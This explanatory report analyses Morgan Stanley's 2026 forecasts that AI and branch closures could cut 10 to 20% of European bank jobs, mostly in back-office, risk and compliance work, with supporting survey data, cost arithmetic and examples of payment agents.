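# Why Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast of European bank job losses centres on back-office, risk and compliance work

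## What Morgan Stanley forecast and which bank jobs it meant

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, produces research for investors on listed companies, including other banks. At the turn of 2026, its analysts estimated that European banks could shed one in ten jobs by 2030 as they adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and close branches. They thought the cuts were most likely to come from "central services", the staff who process, check and control a bank's business but don't sell to its customers.

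Morgan Stanley has not published the note. The fullest public account of it is a Financial Times article, available in The Irish Times as *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’*. PYMNTS's *AI Could Help Eliminate 200K EU Banking Jobs By 2030* dates the Financial Times story to 31 December 2025, though later coverage usually dates the forecast to January.

The analysts looked at 35 lenders that employ about 2.12 million people, so a 10% reduction would mean about 212,000 fewer jobs. The Financial Times gave the period as five years, or roughly 42,000 jobs a year at an even pace. FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI* gives four years, which would raise the pace to 53,000 a year, but the Financial Times is the more authoritative source.

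Morgan Stanley's forecast of 212,000 job losses rests on both AI and branch closures. No public account breaks the figure down by cause, or by back office, middle office, risk management and compliance. Attributing all the losses to AI therefore goes beyond the forecast. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morgan Stanley banks artificial intelligence puts 200,000 jobs in Europe at risk* went further and presented new branch closures as a result of AI. The two causes do overlap. A customer who applies for a loan by phone gives the bank less reason to keep a branch open, and also submits the application in a form that software can process.

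The Financial Times wrote that cuts were "most likely" to come from central services. FStech changed this statement about likelihood into a claim about a majority, "most of the cuts". The Financial Times subheading, which said back and middle offices would bear the brunt, supports FStech's reading, but headline writers rather than the analysts may have chosen those words.

### The functions of a bank, through a mortgage and a trade

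The same job can sit in different departments at different banks, so following a transaction is the easiest way to see how the work is divided.

Suppose a couple wants to borrow €300,000 to buy a €375,000 flat. An adviser, in a branch or by video, explains the products, records their income and takes the application. The adviser works in the **front office**, the staff who deal with customers and bring in revenue. It includes branch staff, investment advisers and traders.

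Before it lends, the bank must by law identify the couple and understand their finances, a duty known as KYC ("know your customer"). The adviser usually collects the passports and payslips. **Compliance**, the staff who check that the bank obeys the law, writes the procedure and takes over difficult cases, such as a deposit that came from a company abroad. It also oversees the anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which the bank uses to detect and report suspicious payments. The KYC and AML duties continue while the couple remain customers.

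An underwriter then checks the application against the bank's lending policy. The loan is 80% of the flat's price, and the repayments have to leave the couple enough to live on. This is **middle-office** work, which checks, values or controls what the front office has agreed. Retail banks seldom use the term and may place their underwriters in a credit or operations department.

The policy comes from **risk management**, the independent function that measures and limits possible losses from loans, markets and operations. Its staff estimate how many borrowers of this kind will default, decide how large a loan may be relative to the property's value, and watch the whole portfolio for problems such as too many loans in a city with an overheated housing market. They are independent in that they answer to a chief risk officer, not to the head of mortgage sales.

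Once the couple accept the offer, the **back office** carries out and records the transaction. Its staff prepare the contract, make sure the land registry has recorded the bank's claim on the flat, pay out the money and set up the monthly collection. They then manage the loan for the next 25 years or so, changing the repayment when the interest rate resets, dealing with any missed instalments, and releasing the claim on the flat once the loan is repaid.

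A securities trade goes through the same functions much faster. For example, a pension fund calls a bank to buy €10 million of a company's bonds. In the front office, a salesperson takes the call and a trader quotes a price. The trader enters the deal in the bank's systems, and the middle office checks that the bond, amount and price match the client's own record. At the end of the day, controllers value whatever the trader still holds using prices from outside the trading desk, so that traders cannot overstate their own results.

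Risk managers add the trader's positions to everything else the bank holds and calculate what the bank could lose if, say, interest rates jumped. If a desk goes over its limit, they can require it to sell. Compliance staff approved the pension fund as a client long before the call. They also search trading records for signs of insider dealing and make sure regulators receive the reports the law requires.

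The back office then exchanges the bonds for the cash, normally within two working days in Europe. It sends instructions to a depository, the institution that holds securities in electronic form, and contacts the other side if their instructions do not match. Software already settles most trades without human help. Staff spend much of their time on the exceptions, so the number of trades is a poor guide to how many people the department employs.

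In the forecast, "central services" means the back office, the middle office, risk management and compliance. Staff in these departments cost the bank money but do not directly earn it any. This matters to investors because of how they measure a bank's efficiency.

### The cost-to-income ratio

Morgan Stanley's analysts presented AI as a chance to improve banks' cost-to-income ratios now that earlier rounds of cost-cutting have run out of steam, The Irish Times reported. The definition is short:

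cost-to-income ratio = operating costs ÷ operating income

A bank with costs of €5.3 billion and income of €10 billion has a cost-to-income ratio of 53%, so it spends 53 cents to earn a euro. A lower ratio means greater efficiency. The bank could reach 50% by cutting costs by €300 million, or by raising income to €10.6 billion while keeping costs the same. The ratio excludes losses on bad loans, so a reckless lender can look efficient for years.

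The European Banking Authority (EBA), a regulatory agency of the European Union, publishes the ratio every quarter. In its *Risk Dashboard Q1 2026* (2026), the average for banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area was 53.0% in March 2026, down from 62.9% in December 2014. Most of that improvement came after the end of 2021, when the ratio was still 60.1%. Over the same period, banks' net interest income rose from 1.25% to 1.61% of their interest-earning assets. Higher interest rates, which banks do not set, probably caused a good part of the improvement.

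More recently, the average cost-to-income ratio has hardly moved. It fell to 52.3% in the third quarter of 2025 because costs dropped faster than income, according to the EBA's *Q3 2025 supervisory data confirm solid and stable asset quality*. By December it was back at 53.2%, the highest level since March 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus banking sector mirrors EU strength despite pressures* (2026). This fits the analysts' remark that cost-cutting is losing momentum, though the changes are small. The largest banks have done better. In TABInsights' *Broad-based growth across business lines and cost discipline improved profitability*, the median ratio for ten leading European banks fell from 50.4% in the first half of 2025 to 48.4% a year later, while their median revenue grew by 6.7%.

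Investors watch the ratio because shareholders own what remains after costs, loan losses and tax, and because managers control costs more directly than income. The Financial Times tied the pressure to return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) and wrote that European returns "persistently lag" American ones. That gap has since become small. The consultancy zeb (2026) put return on equity in early 2026 at 13.4% for Western European banks and 13.7% for American banks.

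Costs remain a pressing subject for European banks even though their returns have improved. S&P Global counted 2,123 mentions of "expenses" or "costs" by European banks in early 2026, a rise of more than 25% and the most since the first quarter of 2023. Filippo Alloatti, head of research on financial companies at the investment manager Federated Hermes, told S&P Global that bank executives talk more and more about AI and that "the punchline is always about bringing down the cost base".

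The Financial Times article names France and Germany as countries where the ratio remains high. In the EBA's figures for March 2026, France had the third-highest ratio of 30 countries and Germany the seventh-highest. The same percentage cut in costs also lowers a high ratio by more. A 5% cut lowers a bank's ratio by 3.5 percentage points if it starts at 70%, but by only 2.25 points if it starts at 45%.

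Banks already include such savings in their plans. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) found that the profit growth banks expect depends on lower staff costs and other administrative expenses. It said this may be "a rather optimistic assumption" because those other expenses include technology, on which banks may need to spend more. A bank that replaces clerks with software saves only the difference between their salaries and the cost of the systems.

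### The note of May 2026

Morgan Stanley's analysts returned to the subject in May 2026 with a note by Giulia Miotto and colleagues. Bloomberg reported it, and Outlook Business relayed the main figures in *European banks could slash up to 20% jobs amid AI push*. The analysts thought AI could raise productivity in banking operations by around 30%. They estimated that this could cut European banks' workforce by 10% to 20% over five years, with much of the decline coming from retirements and other voluntary departures.

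*Morgan Stanley thinks European banks are full of old staff*, an article on the recruitment site eFinancialCareers, quotes the note directly. It gives the same range and places the losses mostly in back-office jobs. It also reports from the note that staff accounted for 61% of European banks' costs in the previous year, up from 57% in 2018.

The 30% figure had also appeared in the earlier forecast, where the analysts wrote that "many banks have quoted efficiency gains" of that size from AI and further digitalisation together. In May, according to Bloomberg, 30% was the analysts' own estimate of what AI could do. Neither figure measures work already saved. Jason Napier, who heads research on European banks at the Swiss bank UBS, told the Financial Times at the time of the first forecast that banks "aren't delivering improved efficiency yet", although he expected AI to change the industry significantly.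 A 30% productivity gain also does not mean 30% fewer jobs, as the lower range forecast for job cuts implies.

Several outlets reported the May note as a doubling. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* and TechRadar's *20% of European Bank jobs at risk due to AI replacement* both gave a new total of 400,000 jobs. The doubling comes from comparing the top of the May range with the single figure from January. The analysts kept their January estimate of 10% as the low case and added a high case twice as large. The Next Web acknowledged later in its article that the outcome might fall between 10% and 20%.

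The range comes to between 212,000 and 424,000 jobs if applied to the 2.12 million staff in the January forecast. This conversion is rough, because Bloomberg's figures, as relayed, are percentages, and Miotto and colleagues may have used a different group of banks. Subtracting one forecast from the other could also mislead, because they cover different periods and possibly different causes. The January forecast ended in 2030, whereas five years from May 2026 runs into 2031. The January total explicitly included branch closures, while reports of the May note attribute the reduction to AI.

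The Next Web also described the January cuts as concentrated in KYC and AML compliance and in "middle-office risk-monitoring". It gave no source for this breakdown, which does not appear in the Financial Times article. If the breakdown came from the note, it would show which compliance jobs the analysts had in mind.

### Hard cases

The Financial Times described central services as divisions that "include" back- and middle-office roles, risk management and compliance, so the category may cover other jobs too. Banks also employ many people in technology, finance, legal affairs and personnel, and it is unclear from public accounts of the forecast whether they count as central services.

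Sources differ on whether software developers count as back-office staff, and this is the case that affects the most jobs. In October 2026 the British bank Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, about 5% of its workforce. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Barclays executives told investors 60% of the cuts, or 3,000 jobs, would fall on "support functions", by which they meant fewer developers. MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026) described the same cuts in terms of AI performing "back-office tasks". An investor's commentary by Barker, in *Gam*, listed banks' software developers separately from their back-office functions.

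MarketWatch was wrong on a strict definition of back-office work, because developers neither carry out payments nor record trades. But eFinancialCareers used a looser definition, staff who do not directly generate revenue, and this includes developers. It makes most sense to count developers within central services in this wider sense but to keep their numbers separate from those of payments or loan-processing staff, because an AI system's ability to write good code does not show that it can sort out a mortgage file with a missing signature.

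Call-centre agents raise the opposite difficulty, because they talk to customers all day but many of their calls, such as requests to replace a card or query a payment, earn the bank nothing. Banks often run their call centres as part of operations, alongside payments. An agent who sells loans by telephone is front-office staff by any definition, but looking after existing accounts is back-office work.

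AI can even split a single agent's job along this line. At Barclays, agents still talked to customers, but generative AI took over summarising the calls in October 2025 and had summarised more than eight million by February 2026. Dong, in *全球大行正“达成共识”*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, presented this as a way to make agents more efficient, not to cut posts.

Jobs in banks' service centres abroad are clearly back-office work, but it is unclear whether they count as European jobs. European banks have moved a good deal of processing and checking to cities such as Kraków in Poland and Pune in India. A clerk in Pune who matches trade records for a German bank does the same back-office work as a clerk in Frankfurt. If the bank owns the centre, the clerk is normally on its payroll and in its headcount. If an outsourcing company employs the clerk, the job is part of that company's headcount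 and probably falls outside the forecast.

The forecast therefore concerns jobs at European banks, some of which may be outside Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore blurred this distinction by reporting that banks on "the old continent" employ 2.12 million people. That figure is the combined staff of 35 lenders, an average of about 60,000 each, and banks of that size usually report a single headcount that includes foreign subsidiaries. The banks that Miotto and colleagues discussed in May included HSBC and Standard Chartered, which are based in London but do most of their business in Asia. Barclays described its own 5,000 cuts as worldwide, though it expected them to affect its British operations most.

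Some of the 212,000 lost posts could therefore be in Pune or Hong Kong, in which case European employment would fall by less than the headline figure. The figure can also understate European losses, because a bank that moves 500 jobs from Frankfurt to its own centre in India reduces employment in Frankfurt without changing its total headcount.

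## Why the forecast puts most cuts in central services

Public accounts of Morgan Stanley's two notes give the conclusion about central services but only parts of the reasoning, which fit together roughly as follows. Central services employ a large share of a bank's staff, and much of their work involves handling documents, applying rules and repeating checks, which AI does well. Banks say that AI and further digitalisation can make them about 30% more efficient. Central-services staff bring in no revenue, so cutting their jobs puts less income at risk than cutting revenue-earning ones. Investors also want more savings, and earlier rounds of cost-cutting can yield little more.

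The points about revenue and the nature of the work come from eFinancialCareers' article on the May note, and may be the journalist's rather than the analysts'.

### How many people work in central services

The clearest public figure comes from UniCredit, an Italian bank with large subsidiaries in Germany, Austria and eastern Europe. According to the May note, UniCredit recently said that half of its staff work in the back office and that it wants to cut this to 25%. It must be using "back office" broadly, since payments, settlement and loan processing would hardly occupy half the staff of a bank with a large branch network. The term probably covers most employees who do not deal with customers, including programmers and accountants.

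Figures for HSBC allow a rough cross-check. eFinancialCareers reports that HSBC has committed to cutting 20,000 jobs using AI, and that Morgan Stanley thinks 20% of the bank's central-services staff could go. If both figures describe the same cuts, HSBC has about 100,000 people in central services, a little under half of its roughly 210,000 employees. But they may not, and HSBC runs big service centres in Asia that many continental banks lack.

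Two international groups are weak evidence for a statement about 35 lenders. A bank that mainly takes deposits and sells mortgages through hundreds of branches would have a larger share of its staff in the front office. The size of central services alone also cannot explain why most of the cuts would fall there. If these departments employ half the staff and every department shrinks at the same rate, they account for half the losses. To account for clearly more than half, they have to shrink faster than the front office, which is also losing branches.

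UniCredit's target also says little about how many jobs will go, because a bank can change its mix of staff without cutting jobs. If 50 of every 100 employees worked in the back office, UniCredit could reduce that share to 25% by moving 25 of them into work with customers. If it only removed back-office posts, it would have to cut about 33 of the 50, leaving 17 in a workforce of 67.

### Documents, rules and repeated checks

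Banks automated the simplest clerical work long ago. A conventional program can compare two trade records if both have the amount in the same field, but it cannot read a payslip in an unfamiliar layout or a letter from a customer's solicitor. Clerks read these documents, copy the relevant facts into the bank's system, compare them with a rule and pass the file on. Language models can read such documents too, so software can now do steps that used to need a person. Many of the results are also easy to verify, for example by checking the income on a loan file against the payslip.

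The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists uses of AI including summarising and classifying documents, writing code, scoring borrowers, verifying customers' identities and looking for unusual transactions. Most of these tasks belong to central services.

Banks also appear to be moving from general assistants to tools for particular processes. The research firm Evident tracks the AI projects that 50 large banks announce. Its *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) reports that AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, made up 31% of new projects in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Most of these agents were in product and service operations. Banks choose which projects to announce, though, and rarely publicise failed ones.

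One reason for doubt is that earlier automation already handles the easy cases. Cases often reach a clerk today because information is missing or contradictory, and a model that reads ordinary payslips well may do much worse on them.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process a document. An AI system does the same work in seconds, but the bank is answerable for mistakes, so the clerk spends six minutes reviewing the result. If one document in ten then needs the full ten minutes of manual work, the average is seven minutes per document and the bank saves 30% of the clerk's time. If the review takes eight minutes, the saving drops to 10%. The bank's review rules can therefore affect the saving as much as the model's quality.

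Front-office staff also do paperwork. According to the EBA's figures, 55% of the banks surveyed already used general-purpose AI or AI agents in processes that involve consumers. Several of the most common uses, such as detecting fraud and helping call-centre agents, could be classed as either front-office or central-services work. Central-services work is therefore better suited to AI than front-office work, but probably by less than the forecast's emphasis suggests.

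### The 30% gain

The 30% figure is likely to be too high because it came from the banks. Executives have a reason to quote large savings to investors, and banks with disappointing results have a reason not to report them. It is also unclear whether the 30% gain refers to the time one task takes, an employee's output or the cost of a whole process.

When AI speeds up one task, the department as a whole saves a smaller share of its time. If a department spends 40% of its time reading documents and AI cuts that time by 30%, the department saves 12% of its hours. To save 30% overall, it would need similar gains in the rest of its work, including meetings, phone calls and disputes with other departments.

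#### Supervisors' surveys

Surveys by supervisors show that banks use AI widely. In September 2025 the EBA reported that 92% of EU banks had deployed it and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's "significant" banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

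There is less information on where in the bank they use AI. Pedro Machado of the ECB's supervisory arm said in a speech, summarised by the consultancy iason (2026), that large banks began with credit-risk models and fraud detection and have since added IT operations, legal analysis and customer service. His list covers central services well, but it also includes the front office and has no percentage for each function.

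The most useful recent figures are British. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit such comparisons. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the AI systems in use, more than any other area.

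That supports the view that financial firms apply AI to central services first. But the sample also includes insurers and investment firms, and a count of systems doesn't measure how many people each one affects. One system that reads every mortgage file could save more labour than 50 small tools in the IT department.

The same survey shows how much firms still leave to people. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. The regulators also asked how far firms let agents act by themselves:

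| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms let AI agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next 12 months. As long as a person has to approve these steps, AI can shorten the preparation but cannot remove the post. But Morgan Stanley's forecasts run to 2030 and 2031, and firms could loosen these limits well before then.

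#### Have the gains arrived?

None of these surveys measured how much labour AI had saved. Lloyds, a British bank, came closer by asking more than 100 senior leaders at UK financial institutions about productivity. FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges* (2026) reports that 59% of institutions said AI had improved it, up from 32% in 2024. But the leaders were judging projects that many of them had approved, and an improvement of 2% would count the same as one of 30%. A worldwide survey by the University of Cambridge also found that AI had so far made firms more efficient rather than created new kinds of business. Software engineering was the most mature use, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

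Analysts disagree about whether efficiency gains are showing in banks' accounts yet. At the end of 2025, Jason Napier of UBS saw no improvement in banks' efficiency and said they had yet to make full use of the new tools. He could already see change in auditing, law and consulting, The Irish Times reported. A few months later, Maria Parra of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS told S&P Global (2026) that operating costs had grown little despite heavy investment because banks were "already getting efficiencies from those technologies".

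Parra's explanation is possible, but total costs cannot show whether it is right, because they also reflect pay settlements, branch closures and the end of earlier restructuring programmes. Napier made his remark a year ago, and banks have deployed many more agents since then. The two disagree mostly about timing, since Napier also expected large changes.

Banks' own targets are a better guide to what they expect from AI alone, and some are modest. Santander, Spain's largest bank, plans to improve its cost-to-income ratio by 9.3 percentage points, to 36%, by 2028. It attributes one point of that to AI, S&P Global reported. If income stayed the same, that point would represent a saving of about 2% of Santander's costs. UniCredit plans to cut costs by 1% a year through 2028 with AI and other technology. A 30% gain in central services would save considerably more if banks used all of it to cut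 posts, so these banks either expect a smaller gain, expect it later or intend to use part of it in other ways.

### Staff who bring in no revenue

A bank that dismisses a mortgage adviser saves a salary but may lose the loans the adviser would have sold. If the adviser costs €80,000 a year and brings in €150,000 of income, removing the post leaves the bank €70,000 worse off, unless a colleague or an app wins the same customers. Removing a back-office post with the same salary cost improves profit by the full €80,000, provided the work still gets done. So even if AI saved the same amount of time in both departments, managers would have a reason to cut back-office posts and let advisers use the spare time to sell more.

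Cutting central services can reduce a bank's income. A couple who wait six weeks for a mortgage decision may borrow elsewhere, and the bank will record the lost income under sales even though underwriting caused the delay. Risk and compliance staff protect income less visibly, by preventing bad loans, fraud and fines. The saving from a smaller department appears in the next quarterly results, but the damage from a missed warning may take years to emerge.

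EU banks reported about 3.9 million operational loss events in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, according to the EBA's June 2026 report. The losses, from failed processes, fraud, legal claims and similar causes, came to €15.2 billion, 5% less than the year before. AI could reduce such losses by catching errors that clerks miss, or increase them if banks remove the people who would have noticed a problem. Bank law also requires banks to maintain risk management and compliance, so a bank cannot shrink these functions as freely as its payments department.

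Cuts could also leave banks with fewer experienced staff in the future. Conor Hillery, co-chief executive of JPMorgan Chase in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, warned in The Irish Times that people must not lose their understanding of the basics in the rush towards AI. His example was junior bankers who no longer learn to build cash-flow models. The same could happen in central services, where people learn to judge difficult files by processing hundreds of easy ones first.

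Banks have known for decades that the back office earns no revenue, which is why they have repeatedly automated it and moved so much of it to cheaper countries. The lack of revenue explains where managers prefer to cut, but it gives no reason to expect larger cuts now than in the past. The argument for larger cuts depends on AI.

### The pressure for more savings

Investors are asking about AI. European bank executives mentioned it 514 times on conference calls in the first quarter of 2026, up from 127 a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

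The analysts' claim that earlier cost-cutting had slowed fits less well with the 2025 figures. Costs at a selection of Europe's largest banks fell by almost 2% that year, after rising 4.9% in 2024. S&P Global's figures do not show how much of the fall will last. Analysts expect these banks' costs to rise by 2.3% over the two years to 2028, while revenue grows by 9.4%. On that forecast, the banks will become more efficient mainly by earning more.

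The funding plans that banks submit to their supervisors are more ambitious. In these plans, staff expenses fall by 0.23% of equity in 2027 and another 0.36% in 2028. Staff cost banks 9.9% of equity in 2025, so the two steps amount to a fall of about 6% relative to equity. If equity grows by 2.5% a year, as banks' core capital did in 2025, staff costs fall by only about 1% in euros. But pay normally rises, and if it rises by 3% a year, banks would need about 7% fewer staff after two years to achieve even that small drop. This is a rough calculation that assumes the rate of pay increases, but it suggests that banks have already planned for cuts at a pace within Morgan Stanley's range.

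The EBA's simplified estimate is that without their planned savings on staff and administration, banks would reach a return on equity of 10.1% in 2028, instead of the 11.2% they project. The EBA considered the lower staff costs plausible, partly because of automation.

A bank under pressure can cut costs in several ways. The options in the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, included automation, outsourcing, moving work abroad and giving up business lines or branches. Outsourcing removes central-services jobs from a bank's headcount even if AI plays no part, so a later fall in these jobs would not by itself prove that the analysts were right about the technology.

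### From a 30% gain to a number of jobs

Morgan Stanley has not published the calculation that leads from productivity to headcount. A simple formula can test whether the reported figures are consistent with one another:

cut in total staff = share of staff in central services × labour saved there × pass-through

Pass-through is the share of saved labour that a bank uses to cut posts. The rest goes into more output, better service or other work for the same people.

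The labour saving depends on what the 30% measures. If each employee produces 30% more, the bank can do the same work with 77% of the staff (1 ÷ 1.3), a saving of 23%. If the same work takes 30% fewer hours, the saving is 30%. Reports of the May note describe a 30% rise in productivity, which suggests the 23% saving. The January note referred to "efficiency gains", which could mean either.

If a bank has half its staff in central services, as UniCredit does, and turns all the labour saved there into fewer posts, its total staff would fall by 11.5% with a 23% saving and by 15% with a 30% saving. The table gives the same calculation for smaller central services and for a bank that turns only half of the saved labour into fewer posts.

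| Share of staff in central services | 23% saved, full pass-through | 30% saved, full pass-through | 23% saved, half pass-through | 30% saved, half pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 7.5% |

On these numbers, a bank could reach Morgan Stanley's low case of 10% only if it had a large share of its staff in central services and turned most of the saved labour into fewer posts. A bank with half its staff in central services would have to convert 87% of the saved labour if the saving is 23%, or 67% if it is 30%. A bank with 30% of its staff there would fall short even if it converted all of it. The January forecast also counted branch closures, which would make up some of the difference.

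The analysts' view of HSBC supports the same conclusion. If all 35 lenders cut 20% of their central-services jobs, and these jobs were half of the 2.12 million, the loss would be 212,000. That equals the January total without any branch job losses. The match is partly due to round numbers, but it shows that a 10% cut in all staff can mean a very deep cut in the departments affected.

If the whole 20% cut in the high case came from central services, they would have to do the same work with 40% less labour, so each remaining employee would have to produce 67% more. Alternatively, central services could shrink by 23% and the other half of the bank by 17%. If productivity gains saved 30% of the labour in central services, the rest of the bank would still have to shrink by 10%.

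A simpler way to reach 20% is to assume that the 30% rise in productivity applies to everybody who works at the bank. The bank then needs 23% less labour, and a pass-through of 87% produces a cut of 20%. According to Outlook Business, the May note referred to productivity in "banking operations", which could mean operations departments or banking in general. If the analysts meant banking in general, their high case would also depend on large job losses in the front office and would not be mainly a forecast about central services.

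All of these figures assume that the workload stays the same. Lending by EU banks to households and companies grew by 2.7% in 2025, according to the EBA. If the workload in central services grew at that rate for five years, it would be 14% larger. A 30% rise in output per employee would then save only 12% of the labour, and the cut in total staff would be 6% instead of 11.5%. However, part of the growth in lending reflects higher prices, and a larger mortgage takes no longer to process than a small one, so the workload probably grows more slowly than lending and would offset less of the cut.

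### Why the expected savings look small

If staff account for 61% of costs, as in the May note, and the eliminated jobs cost as much as the average job, cutting 10% of staff saves 6.1% of costs and cutting 20% saves 12.2%. But the analysts expected savings of only 4% to 9%, according to eFinancialCareers. No public account of the note explains the difference.

Lower pay in the affected posts is one possible explanation for the gap. To explain all of it, these posts would have to cost two-thirds to three-quarters of the average. That seems plausible for processing clerks, since a bank's average includes traders and senior bankers, and more so for staff in Kraków or Pune. It seems less plausible for compliance lawyers and people who build risk models. The analysts also expected many departures to come through retirement, and older employees tend to earn more than younger colleagues in the same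 job.

Spending on technology could have the same effect. In the EBA's data for 2025, information and communication technology made up 32.1% of banks' administrative expenses other than staff, or about 14% of staff and administrative costs combined. This spending would have to rise by roughly 15% in the low case and 23% in the high case to absorb the missing savings. Such increases are plausible because old systems remain expensive to run, and a bank that adds AI agents to a 30-year-old payments system has to pay for both. In the EBA's survey, 72% of banks named core banking and payment systems as a major source of technology spending.

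The analysts may also have used a wider definition of costs to estimate the savings. The EBA's total for banks' expenses includes losses on bad loans, provisions and other items. Staff costs make up only 44% of that total, so cutting them by 10% to 20% would save 4.4% to 8.8%, very close to the reported range. This could be a coincidence, because the 61% in the same note implies a narrower definition. The analysts may also have deducted severance pay, though this would reduce the savings only for the first year or two.

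The financial gain is smaller than one might expect from the number of jobs lost. If its income did not change, a bank with the EU's average cost-to-income ratio of 53% would lower that ratio to 50.9% by cutting costs by 4%, or to 48.2% by cutting them by 9%. In the low case, banks would therefore cut one job in ten to improve the ratio by about two percentage points. Santander plans an improvement more than four times as large by 2028, mostly without AI.

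### Earlier forecasts

Morgan Stanley was not the first to expect AI to reduce bank employment. In June 2024 the American bank Citi estimated that 54% of banking jobs had a high potential for automation and that AI could assist the people in another 12%. Citi was describing what the technology might be able to do and gave no date by which the jobs would go. In the formula above, its estimate relates only to the labour that AI could save, not to pass-through.

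In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company Bloomberg, forecast that banks worldwide would cut up to 200,000 jobs over three to five years. It considered jobs in the back office, middle office and operations most at risk. It had asked banks' chief information and technology officers, who on average expected a net cut of 3% of staff.

The headline number is almost the same as Morgan Stanley's a year later, but Morgan Stanley's figure covers 35 European lenders, where it represents 10% of staff. The difference between 3% and 10% does not measure how far expectations of AI rose during 2025, because the forecasts cover different groups of banks and periods and use different methods, and Morgan Stanley also counted branch closures. The two forecasts are more similar on which departments would lose jobs than on how many jobs they would lose.

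## What AI does in back-office work: payments, loan files, customer calls and software

Banks' descriptions of their AI tools give some idea of how much labour the tools save, though nearly all the figures come from the banks or their suppliers. The descriptions often cover payment enquiries and reconciliation (matching two sets of records), loan files, customer calls and software development.

### Scripts, language models and agents

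Banks automated much of their back office before they had language models. The oldest tools are scripts, programs that follow fixed rules such as "if the amount and the reference match, close the item". Later, banks added bots, which click through other programs' screens as a clerk would, and text recognition, which turns a scanned page into characters. These tools work well until something changes, such as the layout of a screen or a payslip.

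BNY is an American bank that handles payments and securities for other institutions. According to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, the leader of a payments team there said that maintaining the bots took so much effort that "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

A language model can read text in unfamiliar wording or layouts and draft a summary or a reply. Somebody still has to act on what it writes. An AI agent takes some of those actions itself, by looking things up in other systems and entering the result.

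BNY's first agent for payments can correct some payments that a script could only reject or put in a clerk's queue. For example, a cross-border payment might give the recipient's address as "York" with no country. The agent uses a mapping service to work out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

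The line between a script and an agent is blurred in practice, so the number of agents at a bank is a poor guide to how much work they do. BNY gave its agent one narrow task so that staff could audit it, and the result is close to a script with a language model inside. In *How AI helps us create long-term value*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO gives a chatbot that blocks debit cards and sets transfer limits as an example of agentic AI. Santander counted more than 280 "process automation agents" across the whole group in mid-2026, while an article it sponsored in Euromoney gave a figure of more than 430 "AI agents and use cases" in Portugal alone. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers to take banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because they lack a clear definition and a way to gauge the return.

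### Payment enquiries and reconciliation

Most payments need no human help. Staff deal with the rest, for example when an address is incomplete or a customer asks where the money has gone. To answer such an enquiry, a clerk traditionally searches several systems for the payment, writes to the other bank and waits. The enquiring bank and its customer hear nothing for five to eight working days on average, according to *Exceptions & Investigations* by the payments consultancy PPI. PPI also cites an estimate by Swift, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, that this work costs the industry about $1.6 billion a year. That sum includes penalties, refunds and tied-up cash as well as staff time.

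BNY now uses a second agent for client enquiries. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled. The agent can read the email, collect the records and draft a reply, which a manager checks for accuracy before it goes out. Toulon (2026) concluded in *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* that operations staff are rapidly becoming supervisors, even those who weren't senior before.

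Microsoft reported that checks on payment details at BNY now take less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that the bank's number of open payment investigations has fallen by nearly 80%. It is unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review.

The 80% also measures the fall in open cases rather than in labour. The number of open cases depends on how many arrive and how long each one stays open. If 100 enquiries arrive a day and each takes five days to resolve, 500 are open at any time. If each takes one day, only 100 are open, which is 80% fewer, but staff still handle 100 enquiries a day. Much of the original delay was time spent waiting for a reply, which frustrated customers but took up few of the bank's working hours.

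Banks could also lose some of this work without AI. Swift's *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025) estimated that a shared case-management system could save 80% of the time spent on simple cross-border investigations by routing cases to the right bank, sending reminders and letting everyone see the status. Swift began rolling the system out gradually in 2026, according to its *Transforming exceptions and investigations*. Under the same programme, banks are replacing free-form postal addresses with structured ones that have a separate country field, so BNY's agent should have fewer addresses to process that contain only "York".

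Reconciliation has a similar history. A bank that keeps a dollar account at an American bank has to compare its ledger with that bank's statement. Scripts match the items that agree, and clerks investigate the rest, such as a payment of $10,000 that appears on the statement as $9,985 because a bank along the way deducted a fee.

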